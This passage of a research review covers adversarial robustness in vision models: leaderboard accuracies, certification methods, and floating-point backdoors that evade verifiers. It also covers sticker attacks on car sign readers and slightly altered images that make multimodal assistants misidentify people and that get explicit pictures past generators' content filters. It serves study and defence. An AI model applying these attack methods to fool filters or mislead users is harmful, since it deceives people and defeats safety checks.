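Near the foot of the list are four published defences with clean accuracy of 89% or more and robust accuracy below 2%.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, and RobustBench lists a second figure where a stronger attack has produced a lower accuracy. The most important correction concerns MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adds an operation to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. Added to the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, it seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. Under PGD with BPDA, the figure dropped to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's. Another defence, built on differential equations, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the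 attack used adversarial examples made on its underlying network. A third fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when the testers used two of AutoAttack's own attacks and restarted one of them, Square Attack, 30 times.

Test results can also depend on which software library supplies the attack. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 102 attacks against nine networks, all with the same limit on computation. For each network they plotted accuracy against the size of perturbation allowed and kept the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each size. An attack's optimality score measures how close its own curve comes to this lowest one. The self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A company that tests its model with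 the weaker library could in good faith report a much higher robust accuracy than the stronger one would give.

All of these figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower them. Only a proof, the subject of the next section, can establish a lower limit.

### How far more data and computing can go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether CIFAR-10 remains unsolved simply because nobody has trained a large enough network on enough data. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from generators of different quality. To the results they fitted a formula of this kind:

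loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and E remains. The quality of the synthetic images affects both B and E, and better images lower E. Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

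The study indicated that earlier record-holding networks were too large and had been trained on too few images. A network less than a third the size of the previous leader reached 71.59% with the same amount of computing. A larger run, on 500 million samples, produced the 73.71% model.

Going much further would take far more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the chips that AI companies use today. Their record model took a little over 10²¹. The estimate is rough, because it extrapolates across almost nine powers of ten from one family of networks on one dataset. But even if it is a million times too high, reaching human level would take almost a thousand times as much computation as the record model.

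The "human level" in this estimate comes from the same small study as the earlier finding that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their labels. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a multimodal model, labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the record model got wrong. The three humans averaged 90.46% across the whole test set, on the assumption that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly. They also mislabelled some of the images in their unaltered form, so the attack did not cause every error. The team judged 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, to be invalid because too few of the four labellers could recognise the original class. Without those images, the model scores 79.49% and the human average rises to 96.46%.

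The human average nearly equals the predicted plateau, and Bartoldson and colleagues take this as support for both. The match may be partly luck, because the labellers saw images built to fool one particular network. The researchers point out that an attack aimed at the labellers would give different numbers.

No model on RobustBench has beaten the 2024 record under the strongest known attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it as first on CIFAR-10 in June 2026. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, is lower, at 42.66%, and was achieved by a 2023 network. MeanSparse appeared to reach 44.78%, but its accuracy fell to 42.25% under the stronger attack.

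### What robustness costs on ordinary images

Papers on robust models seldom report how well the same network would do after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the two for 186 models from RobustBench. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, 30 robust models had an average clean accuracy of 73.12%, 8.52 points below ordinary models of the same architecture. All 30 comparisons use a published figure for the exact architecture, but these figures come from the original training recipes rather than later, improved ones, so the true accuracy gap may be larger.

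The CIFAR comparisons are looser because, for 94 models, Bunzel found no ordinary result for the exact architecture and used one from a related architecture as a proxy. For example, the figure for WideResNet-40-8 stands in for that of the much larger WideResNet-70-16. Excluding the proxies changes the average gap little on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget, from 7.59 points to 7.92. On CIFAR-100 it reduces the gap from 17.47 points to 13.96, but leaves only ten models in the calculation.

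Bunzel also reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 entry has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy, which puts it 5.9 points behind the best ordinary model on unaltered images. That entry, MeanSparse, falls to 73.10% robust accuracy under the stronger attack, but its clean accuracy is unchanged. An average loss of accuracy can also be spread unevenly across classes and groups of people, which a later section covers.

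Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that for some tasks a classifier cannot be made robust without losing accuracy on unaltered inputs. A version of their example has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average shifted by 0.03 towards the label. The average of all the weak features predicts the label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can reverse the shift, and the same average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

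No clever design can escape the choice in this example. If the strong feature is right with probability p, and a classifier has clean accuracy of at least c, then

robust accuracy ≤ (1 − c) · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier that reaches 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The weak features are what Ilyas and colleagues call useful but non-robust, and giving them up lowers clean accuracy.

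Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real images do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They found that images of different classes in standard datasets were more than twice as far apart as the usual limit on how much an attack may alter an image. No altered image could therefore be within that limit of two classes at once, so a classifier could label every image and all its permitted variants correctly without losing accuracy. They attributed the loss of accuracy to the way people train networks.

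The reply proves that such a classifier exists for the images in those datasets, but not that a network can learn it from a limited number of examples. The human test on CIFAR-10 also counts against the reply, because for 39% of the 727 invalid images most people saw the same wrong class as the network. If a change within the budget can make people see a horse as something else, no classifier can both match people's labels and give the same label before and after the change.

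The leaderboard results nevertheless support Yang and colleagues on how much of the loss in accuracy is necessary. Between 2018 and 2024 the best models improved in both clean and robust accuracy, which could not have happened if all of the early losses had been inherent. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, recovers more accuracy by blending the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. On CIFAR-100 it has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, against 75.22% and 42.66% for the leaderboard's top model, so it gains almost eight points on unaltered images and loses less than one point under attack. Some loss is probably unavoidable, but present methods lose more accuracy than they have to.

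### Robust networks and human judgement

Adversarial training would be more useful if it also taught networks to draw the boundaries between classes where people draw them. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four of the most robust ImageNet networks do this. They paired the networks and chose two classes, such as lion and race car. A search program then adjusted the input to an image generator until one network favoured "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels for the resulting 1,008 images, with ten people judging each image.

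On images built to make it disagree with another network, each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. Much of this result comes from the design. The two networks always disagree, so exactly one of them agrees with whichever label a person picks, and the average over the four networks has to be 50%. Reznik and colleagues answer that the individual rates could still have differed widely. In their simulations, if one network had shared people's judgements, it would have agreed with them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, and the other three would have agreed well below half the time.

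A better test uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people who saw the same image agreed 81.3% of the time. The networks could have matched people on every image, so the way the images were made did not guarantee the 14-point gap. The gap may still be larger than it would be on everyday photographs, because the images were hard cases for similar networks.

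These results are consistent with the networks' robust accuracy, which covers only tiny changes to real photographs. The generated images fall outside that range, and adversarial training does not directly teach a network how to classify them. Among the 17 networks, those that withstood attacks better did not agree with people significantly more often. All 17 were adversarially trained, so the results do not show whether adversarial training brings networks closer to human judgement than ordinary training does.

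## Robustness that can be proved

A certificate is a proof that no change to a given image within a stated limit alters a model's prediction. A failed attack does not prove this, because a future attack might still find an adversarial example within that limit.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which its robustness can be certified. It is a lower limit on the model's robust accuracy. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that being robust and being certifiable are separate properties. A network may be very hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a formula gives the distance from an image to the nearest border between classes, but that distance may be tiny, which would make the classifier easy to fool.

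Deciding exactly whether an adversarial example exists for a given image is NP-complete for deep networks, so the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Practical methods therefore try only to prove that no such example exists, and an image may still be robust when they fail to find a proof.

### Bounding each layer's outputs

Interval bound propagation calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit in a network could take. For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. Its two hidden units are h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and it answers "cat" when h₁ − h₂ is positive.

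1. The attacker can move x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4.
2. So h₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and h₂ between 0 and 0.4.
3. So h₁ − h₂ is at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the answer "cat" has a certificate.

With a budget of 0.2, the same steps give a lower bound of −0.2 and no certificate. The answer is still safe, because the true minimum of h₁ − h₂ is 0.2. The bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.3, with the highest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.7. In a deep network, this error builds up from layer to layer.

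*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) found that interval bounds are often loose on ordinary networks but become tight on networks trained with them. Its largest test used a downscaled version of ImageNet. Networks in this line of work have stayed small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) follows recent practice in using seven-layer networks, with ℓ∞ perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

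### Networks built to change slowly

Another approach limits how fast a network's scores can change as the image changes. A network F has a Lipschitz constant L if, for any two images x and x′,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖₂

Suppose that the top score leads the runner-up by a margin M. A change of length r moves the list of scores by at most L·r. In the worst case, the change lowers the top score and raises the runner-up equally, which closes the gap by √2·L·r. The prediction therefore cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

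M / (√2 · L)

The network computes M anyway, so the certificate costs no more than an ordinary prediction.

A large margin is weak evidence of robustness unless L is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary 56-layer network, the correct class led by 10.2, but a change with an ℓ2 length of about 0.07 eliminated the lead. In a network with L = 1, a lead of only 0.34 gave a certified radius of about 0.24.

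Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid L for the whole network, but it is usually too large to be useful. If each of 20 layers can double a change, the product is about a million. Engineers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of 1, often by using weight matrices that rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, and train them to produce large margins. Attention, the central operation in transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

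### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing places no conditions on the network's design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the method its standard form. It turns any base classifier into a smoothed classifier, whose answer is the class that the base classifier gives most often when someone adds random Gaussian noise to the image. The noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel value. To certify an image, a program does the following:

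1. It classifies 100 noisy copies of the image and notes the most common class.
2. It classifies 100,000 new noisy copies and counts how often that class appears.
3. From the count it computes p, a lower bound on the class's true probability that is correct with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, it returns the class and the ℓ2 radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. It equals 0 when p is 0.5 and 2.33 when p is 0.99.

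The proof considers the worst base classifier consistent with p. If an attacker shifts the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The shift does the most damage when the border between the winning class and the rest is a flat surface perpendicular to δ. That border lies σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the centre of the cloud, and the shift moves the centre ‖δ‖ closer to it. The winning class therefore keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone.

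With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. An attacker could use this allowance to turn one pixel value from black to white, which has an ℓ2 length of 1. Spread over the whole image, it buys much less. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of

√150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 6.1

The certificate covers a change to every value only up to 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003. That is only 0.76 of one grey level.

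More noise would not solve this, because certifying 4/255 on every value with p = 0.99 would require a σ of 2.6, more than twice the distance from black to white. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any kind of noise that guarantees a fixed ℓ∞ budget for every base classifier has to grow with the number of pixels until it obscures the image. The best ℓ∞ certificates from smoothing still come from converting ℓ2 ones, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

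### What sampling costs

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, so they certified only 500. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies agree, p is about 0.99993 and R is 3.81σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. With 1,000 copies and the same σ, the limit would be 1.23.

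Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong because the noisy copies may be unrepresentative. For 50,000 images, up to 50 certificates could be false on average. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) consider this risk unacceptable where security is critical, and object that reducing it takes many more copies. By Cohen's formula, however, cutting the chance of error to one in a million takes only twice as many copies if the largest possible radius is to stay at 3.81σ. With the same number of copies, that radius falls to 3.64σ.

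Predicting without a certificate takes far less time. With 100 copies, the smoothed classifier took 0.15 seconds but abstained on 12% of ImageNet images because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can raise the abstention rate, since a change slightly smaller than R can bring the vote close to a tie. The certificate rules out a wrong answer in that case, but the system may still abstain.

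### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

In 2019 smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet images. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of their sample at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. They trained a different classifier for each noise level, and stronger noise lowered accuracy on clean images, from 67% for the classifier used at radius 0.5 to 44% for the one used at radius 3.

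*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised the figure at radius 0.5 to 71%. It put a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier, without retraining either. The classifier then receives cleaned images instead of noisy ones. The cleaning also introduces distortions, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improved the certificates by making the classifier robust to them. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) compared methods on ImageNet. Diffusion methods still performed best, but they took 9 to 12 times as long as the paper's own method.

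*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports certified accuracy of 44.3% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75 and 32.7% on ImageNet at 1.5, higher than the methods it compares against. It also reports 5.42% on ImageNet at a radius of 2 with σ = 0.25. Under Cohen's formula, certifying that radius at that noise level would take about 10¹⁶ noisy copies per image. If the figure is right, the certificate must depend on more than the vote over noisy copies, so I would not rank this method against ordinary smoothing.

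Researchers have improved Lipschitz networks by making them larger. Hu and colleagues trained networks with up to two billion weights, using spatial shifts in place of convolutions. Making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised its certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% on a 400-class subset of ImageNet, at an ℓ2 radius of 1. Increasing the depth from 64 to 128 layers at a fixed width made almost no difference.

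| Method | Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model, Carlini and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.5 | 71% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 1 | 37% |
| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 1 | 22.4% |
| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 41.2% |
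| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 81.7% |
| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 55.8% |

At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, the 2026 Lipschitz network is well behind the smoothing result of 2019, but it needs one forward pass instead of 100,000, and its certificates involve no sampling error.

The 81.7% on CIFAR-10 isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard's best accuracy under attack, 73.71%, because the leaderboard allows much larger changes to the image. Its ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows a change with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, about 12 times the certified radius.

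### From a certificate to safety

A supplier who argues that a certified system is safe from attack has to assume that the original prediction was right, that the installed software computes what the proof describes, and that the attacker changes the input no more than the proof allows.

A certificate does not show that a prediction is correct. If a model is confidently wrong about an image, a certificate proves that it stays wrong throughout the surrounding region. Certified accuracy excludes such cases, but it can only be computed on images with known labels. Images in use have no labels, so a radiologist cannot use a certificate to check whether the reading of a scan is correct. Even a correct answer can become wrong if the perturbation budget is large enough, as with the MNIST digits that turned into other digits while the certified model kept its answer.

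A proof of robustness can fail to hold for the software that runs the network, because most proofs assume exact numbers and computers round. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid sums like this in a digit classifier, which then read nearly all digits correctly at one precision and almost none at the other. None of the verification programs they tested caught every such backdoor. Because the backdoors were deliberate, the result matters most to a buyer who does not trust the supplier, but networks without backdoors have a milder form of the problem. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) used rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii. It had a 15% success rate on an MNIST network when only the computed length of the change, which is also rounded,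 had to fall within the radius.

Certification programs can also contain ordinary mistakes. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) showed that attackers could exploit errors in earlier programs for Lipschitz networks. Many such programs estimate the Lipschitz constant L with a method that approaches the true value from below. Stopping early makes L too small, which makes the certified radius too large, since the radius is the margin divided by √2·L. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement and proved the code itself correct. For smoothing, *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) offers a version that accounts for rounding with almost no extra overhead on images. Szász and colleagues have no comparable remedy for verification programs and expect that one would require detailed knowledge of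 the machine that runs the network.

The supplier cannot control whether an attacker stays within the budget. A camera system certifies the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the alteration was smaller than the certified radius, the original image lies inside the certified region, and the model would have given it the same answer. A larger alteration can move the image far into the region of a wrong class, where the wrong answer receives a valid certificate. Such an alteration can cover very little of the image. A black sticker of 10 by 10 pixels on a white wall covers 0.2% of a 224 by 224 image, but the change has an ℓ2 length of 17.3, about 15 times the radius in the worked example.

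## Printed patterns, unrestricted changes and attacks on multimodal assistants

Most of the defences described so far are meant to stop an attacker who changes many pixels by a small amount. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes invisible, and found no convincing example.

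Most of the attackers they describe can make changes that anyone would notice. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but his viewers will accept a cropped picture or one filmed off a television screen. A spammer who hides an advertisement in an image creates the whole image himself, so it does not have to stay close to any original. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its camera.

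Papers on defences often used the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misses it. Gilmer and colleagues answer that this attacker could simply put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Cars also have to cope with signs that the wind has blown over, so their designers cannot rely on the sign detector alone.

They add that a defence can make some attacks easier. An attacker who can choose any image may submit ordinary photographs until the model gets one wrong. Based on the clean accuracies on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, this would take an average of about 19 photographs for the ordinary network, 8 for the adversarially trained network of 2018, and 16 for the 2024 record holder.

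### Small changes as a minimum test

Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both this criticism and a reply to it, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). In the reply, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues accept that norm-bounded attacks do not match real threats well, but argue that a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call resistance to small changes a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters.

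This argument holds if the realistic attacker can do everything the norm-bounded one can. Someone who uploads a file to a website controls every pixel and can therefore exploit a content filter that fails against tiny changes, whereas someone who puts a sticker on a road sign controls neither the camera nor the rest of the scene. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that the usual threat model is too weak, because real attackers can make large changes, and also too strong, because it gives the attacker complete control of the input. The minimum test is therefore more informative about uploaded images than about cameras in the street.

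There is little evidence that criminals use these methods. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, a team from industry and universities, could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks and concludes that defenders can largely reduce the risk with measures outside machine learning. Neither finding rules out attacks that nobody noticed or reported.

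### Patterns that work from many viewpoints

An attack on a physical object has to keep working as the camera moves and the light changes. A pattern that fools a model from one exact position may fail a metre further on. Attackers therefore look for a pattern that works well on average over many views:

max over δ of E[ J(θ, t(x + δ), y) ]

Here t is one way the camera might see the object, for example from 20 metres away, at an angle and in evening light. E is the average over many such views, and J is the model's loss, as before. Suppose pattern A produces a loss of 9 from one viewpoint and 0.5 from each of nine others, while pattern B produces a loss of 2 from all ten. A's average is 1.35 and B's is 2, so the search selects B. The attacker usually limits δ to the area of a sticker or poster but allows changes of any size within it.

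*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists six studies from 2017 to 2024 that used stickers or posters to hide a traffic sign from a detector or to make it report a false one. Gilmer and colleagues point out that any passer-by could see the stickers on the early stop signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered speed limit signs that consistently fooled a car's sign reader in real driving conditions.

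### Tests on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues tested such attacks on four commercially sold car models from 2023 and 2024, each from a different brand. They rebuilt three published methods for hiding a sign from a detector. Because manufacturers keep their software secret, they designed the patterns to fool two public detectors and relied on them to fool the cars as well. They drove each car towards stop signs, 25 mph signs or both, depending on which it could read, and repeated every test three times.

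| Method | Success on other academic models, as first published | Combinations that worked on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 |

Both successful attacks hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. FTE's inventors had reported success against one commercial vehicle, but the method failed on all four cars here. None of the three teams had published its code, so some of the failures may be due to differences between the rebuilt versions and the originals.

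Wang and colleagues suggest that a design they call spatial memorization is one reason for the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. An attack can hide a sign from such a car only if it works at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If an attack works 90% of the time at each of 20 independent moments, it hides the sign on only 12% of approaches. One success is enough to make the car report a false sign, so an attack that works only 10% of the time at each of those moments would succeed on 88% of approaches. Successive camera frames resemble each other, so the real difference is smaller than in this example, but hiding a sign is still harder. Accounting for memory lowers the success rates of some published hiding attacks from about 50% to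 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker has full access to the detector.

However, memory does not explain the pattern in the road tests. The car without memory resisted all six attacks, and the car that missed the stop signs has a memory for them. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own software may matter more.

The tests took place at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park. The attackers could not adjust their patterns to a particular car, but someone who owned the same model could practise on it. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands, so the true share could be much lower.

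### Attacks missing from training

Adversarial training may not protect a model against kinds of change it wasn't trained on. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defended MNIST model of the time, which had been trained against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They changed the background by any amount but left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone. The digits were still readable, but the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the model. This attack required no knowledge of the model and took a median of six attempts.

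*MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including norm-bounded changes, spatial transformations and changes of colour, each at 20 strengths. Defences had improved average robustness, but every model did worse than random guessing against the worst-case attack. For example, a model with 60% accuracy under eight attacks and 5% under the ninth would average 54%, but an attacker who knew the model's weakness would use the ninth. The worst-case result also depends on how strong the benchmark allows the attacks to be, so it does not mean that every mild change of colour defeats these models.

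Later work tries to add new attacks to a model's training as they appear. Talluri describes a 2025 method that helps a model keep its resistance to earlier attacks while it trains on new ones. The method was tested on more than 100 combinations of attacks, but it offers no guarantee against types of attack absent from its training.

### Assistants that perceive a different picture

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, describe how an attacker can benefit from subtle changes to a picture. People increasingly ask multimodal assistants whether a photograph is genuine or which product to buy. The attacker alters the picture slightly so that the assistant perceives something else and gives a confident answer based on that misperception. Users assume that the assistant has seen what they see.

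The researchers used only techniques known for years. They prepared their images on public models and then showed them to closed commercial assistants. They report success rates of 22% to 100% across six models in tests of mistaken identity and content filters. The identity test used 90 altered photographs of ten public figures.

| Assistant | Failed to name the right person | Named the person the attacker chose |
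|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

Hiding a person's identity from an assistant was much easier than making it name a particular other person. In the main filter test, three image generators refused to edit any of ten explicit pictures but accepted 70% to 100% of the altered versions, depending on the generator and on what the alteration imitated.

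Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not prevent this, because the model applies its rules to what it perceives. In one test the picture showed an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, altered to resemble a prenatal supplement. Five of six assistants said in every attempt that it was safe to take during pregnancy. That would have been a reasonable answer about the supplement, and the question gave them no reason to refuse. (This test needed larger changes than most, because assistants can read the text on a packet.)

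A rule against answering a whole class of questions can help, since it does not depend on recognising the image correctly. Zhang and colleagues left GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 out of the identity test because both declined to identify people. But the two assistants did not follow this rule consistently, and both named the wrong person every time they saw an altered article about an actor's death.

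The person asking the question usually gets no warning, because the photograph looks ordinary and the answer fits the question. A long answer can expose the error by naming an object that is not in the picture. Zhang and colleagues also admit that an attentive viewer may notice their changes as odd textures in a sharp image. When they halved the size of the changes, assistants almost never named the person the attacker had chosen.

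These results only partly answer the challenge from Gilmer and colleagues. The attacks require a picture that looks normal to people who see it, but most would still succeed if a little noise were visible. They fit what Gilmer and colleagues call "non-suspicious" or "content-preserving" attacks, which the 2018 paper already considered realistic. However, methods developed for small changes now work against products that people consult for advice. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the attacks themselves and do not report finding criminals who use them.

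They told xAI, the company behind Grok, about their findings on 3 February 2026 and say they received no response. They do not expect a robust image model soon and point out that attackers can test images privately before posting them. Even if a defence stopped 95% of attempts, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. They suggest changing the systems around the model instead, such as by showing users more of the assistant's reasoning, using cryptography to tie a photograph to the camera that took it, and limiting how widely platforms spread an assistant's answers.

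### When success is harder to define

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that generative models have made research on attacks and defences harder at every stage. Researchers can easily check whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded, but with a model that writes free text, they first have to decide what counts as a harmful answer. There is also no natural limit on what an attacker may type. Two of the paper's four authors also worked on the study of assistants.

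Testing is also harder. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, which may count any reply that is not a refusal as harmful. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. Companies also update closed models without notice, so researchers cannot be sure that they are repeating an earlier test on the same system.

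Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy versions to real threats. Another is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept this may be true of typical attacks, but they see little improvement against the strongest. A third is that several layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough. They agree that these protect users, but warn that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.

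Rando and colleagues' argument is mainly about text and applies less to altered images. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so gradients still guide the search for an attack, whereas words must be replaced whole. The identity test also has a clear measure of success, because each photograph shows a known person and each attack has a chosen target. Other parts of the assistant study face the problems that Rando and colleagues describe. In a test of whether assistants would call famous news photographs fake, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and the success rates ranged from 37.5% to 100%. Most of the assistants were also closed products.

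## Robustness to new conditions and reliance on the wrong cues

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can happen when fog comes down, a hospital buys a new scanner, or a biologist moves a wildlife camera to another forest. Most changes that a vision system encounters are like these and involve no attacker.

*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a formal version. Let p(x, y) be the probability of meeting image x with label y. It is the product of p(y), which is how common the class is, and p(x|y), which describes what images of that class look like. A shift can change either part, and in practice it usually takes one or more of these forms:

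- **Degraded images.** The scenes stay the same, but noise, blur, bad weather or file compression spoils the picture.
- **New places or cameras.** The objects appear from other angles, in other light or through other equipment.
- **Changed class frequencies.** Each class looks as it did before, but some classes have become more common.
- **Broken correlations.** Something that used to accompany a class, such as a typical background, no longer does.

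Changed class frequencies alter p(y), and the other three alter p(x|y). A change in p(y) alone can change a model's accuracy. Suppose a model detects 80% of tumours and correctly clears 96% of healthy scans. If 10% of scans show a tumour, its overall accuracy is 94.4%. At a specialist clinic where half the scans do, its overall accuracy is 88%, although its accuracy on each kind of scan is unchanged.

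Adversarial training and robustness certificates offer little protection against new conditions, because they cover only a small neighbourhood around each image. Brightening an image by a tenth of the full pixel range changes it by 0.1 in ℓ∞ norm, more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. A photograph of a different dog in a different garden is much further away.

### Fog, blur and noise

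*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test for degraded images. It uses programs to apply 15 kinds of corruption, including camera noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 3.75 million test images in total.

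ImageNet-C measures a model's average performance on corruptions not designed for any particular model, whereas robust accuracy measures its worst-case performance. A model can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

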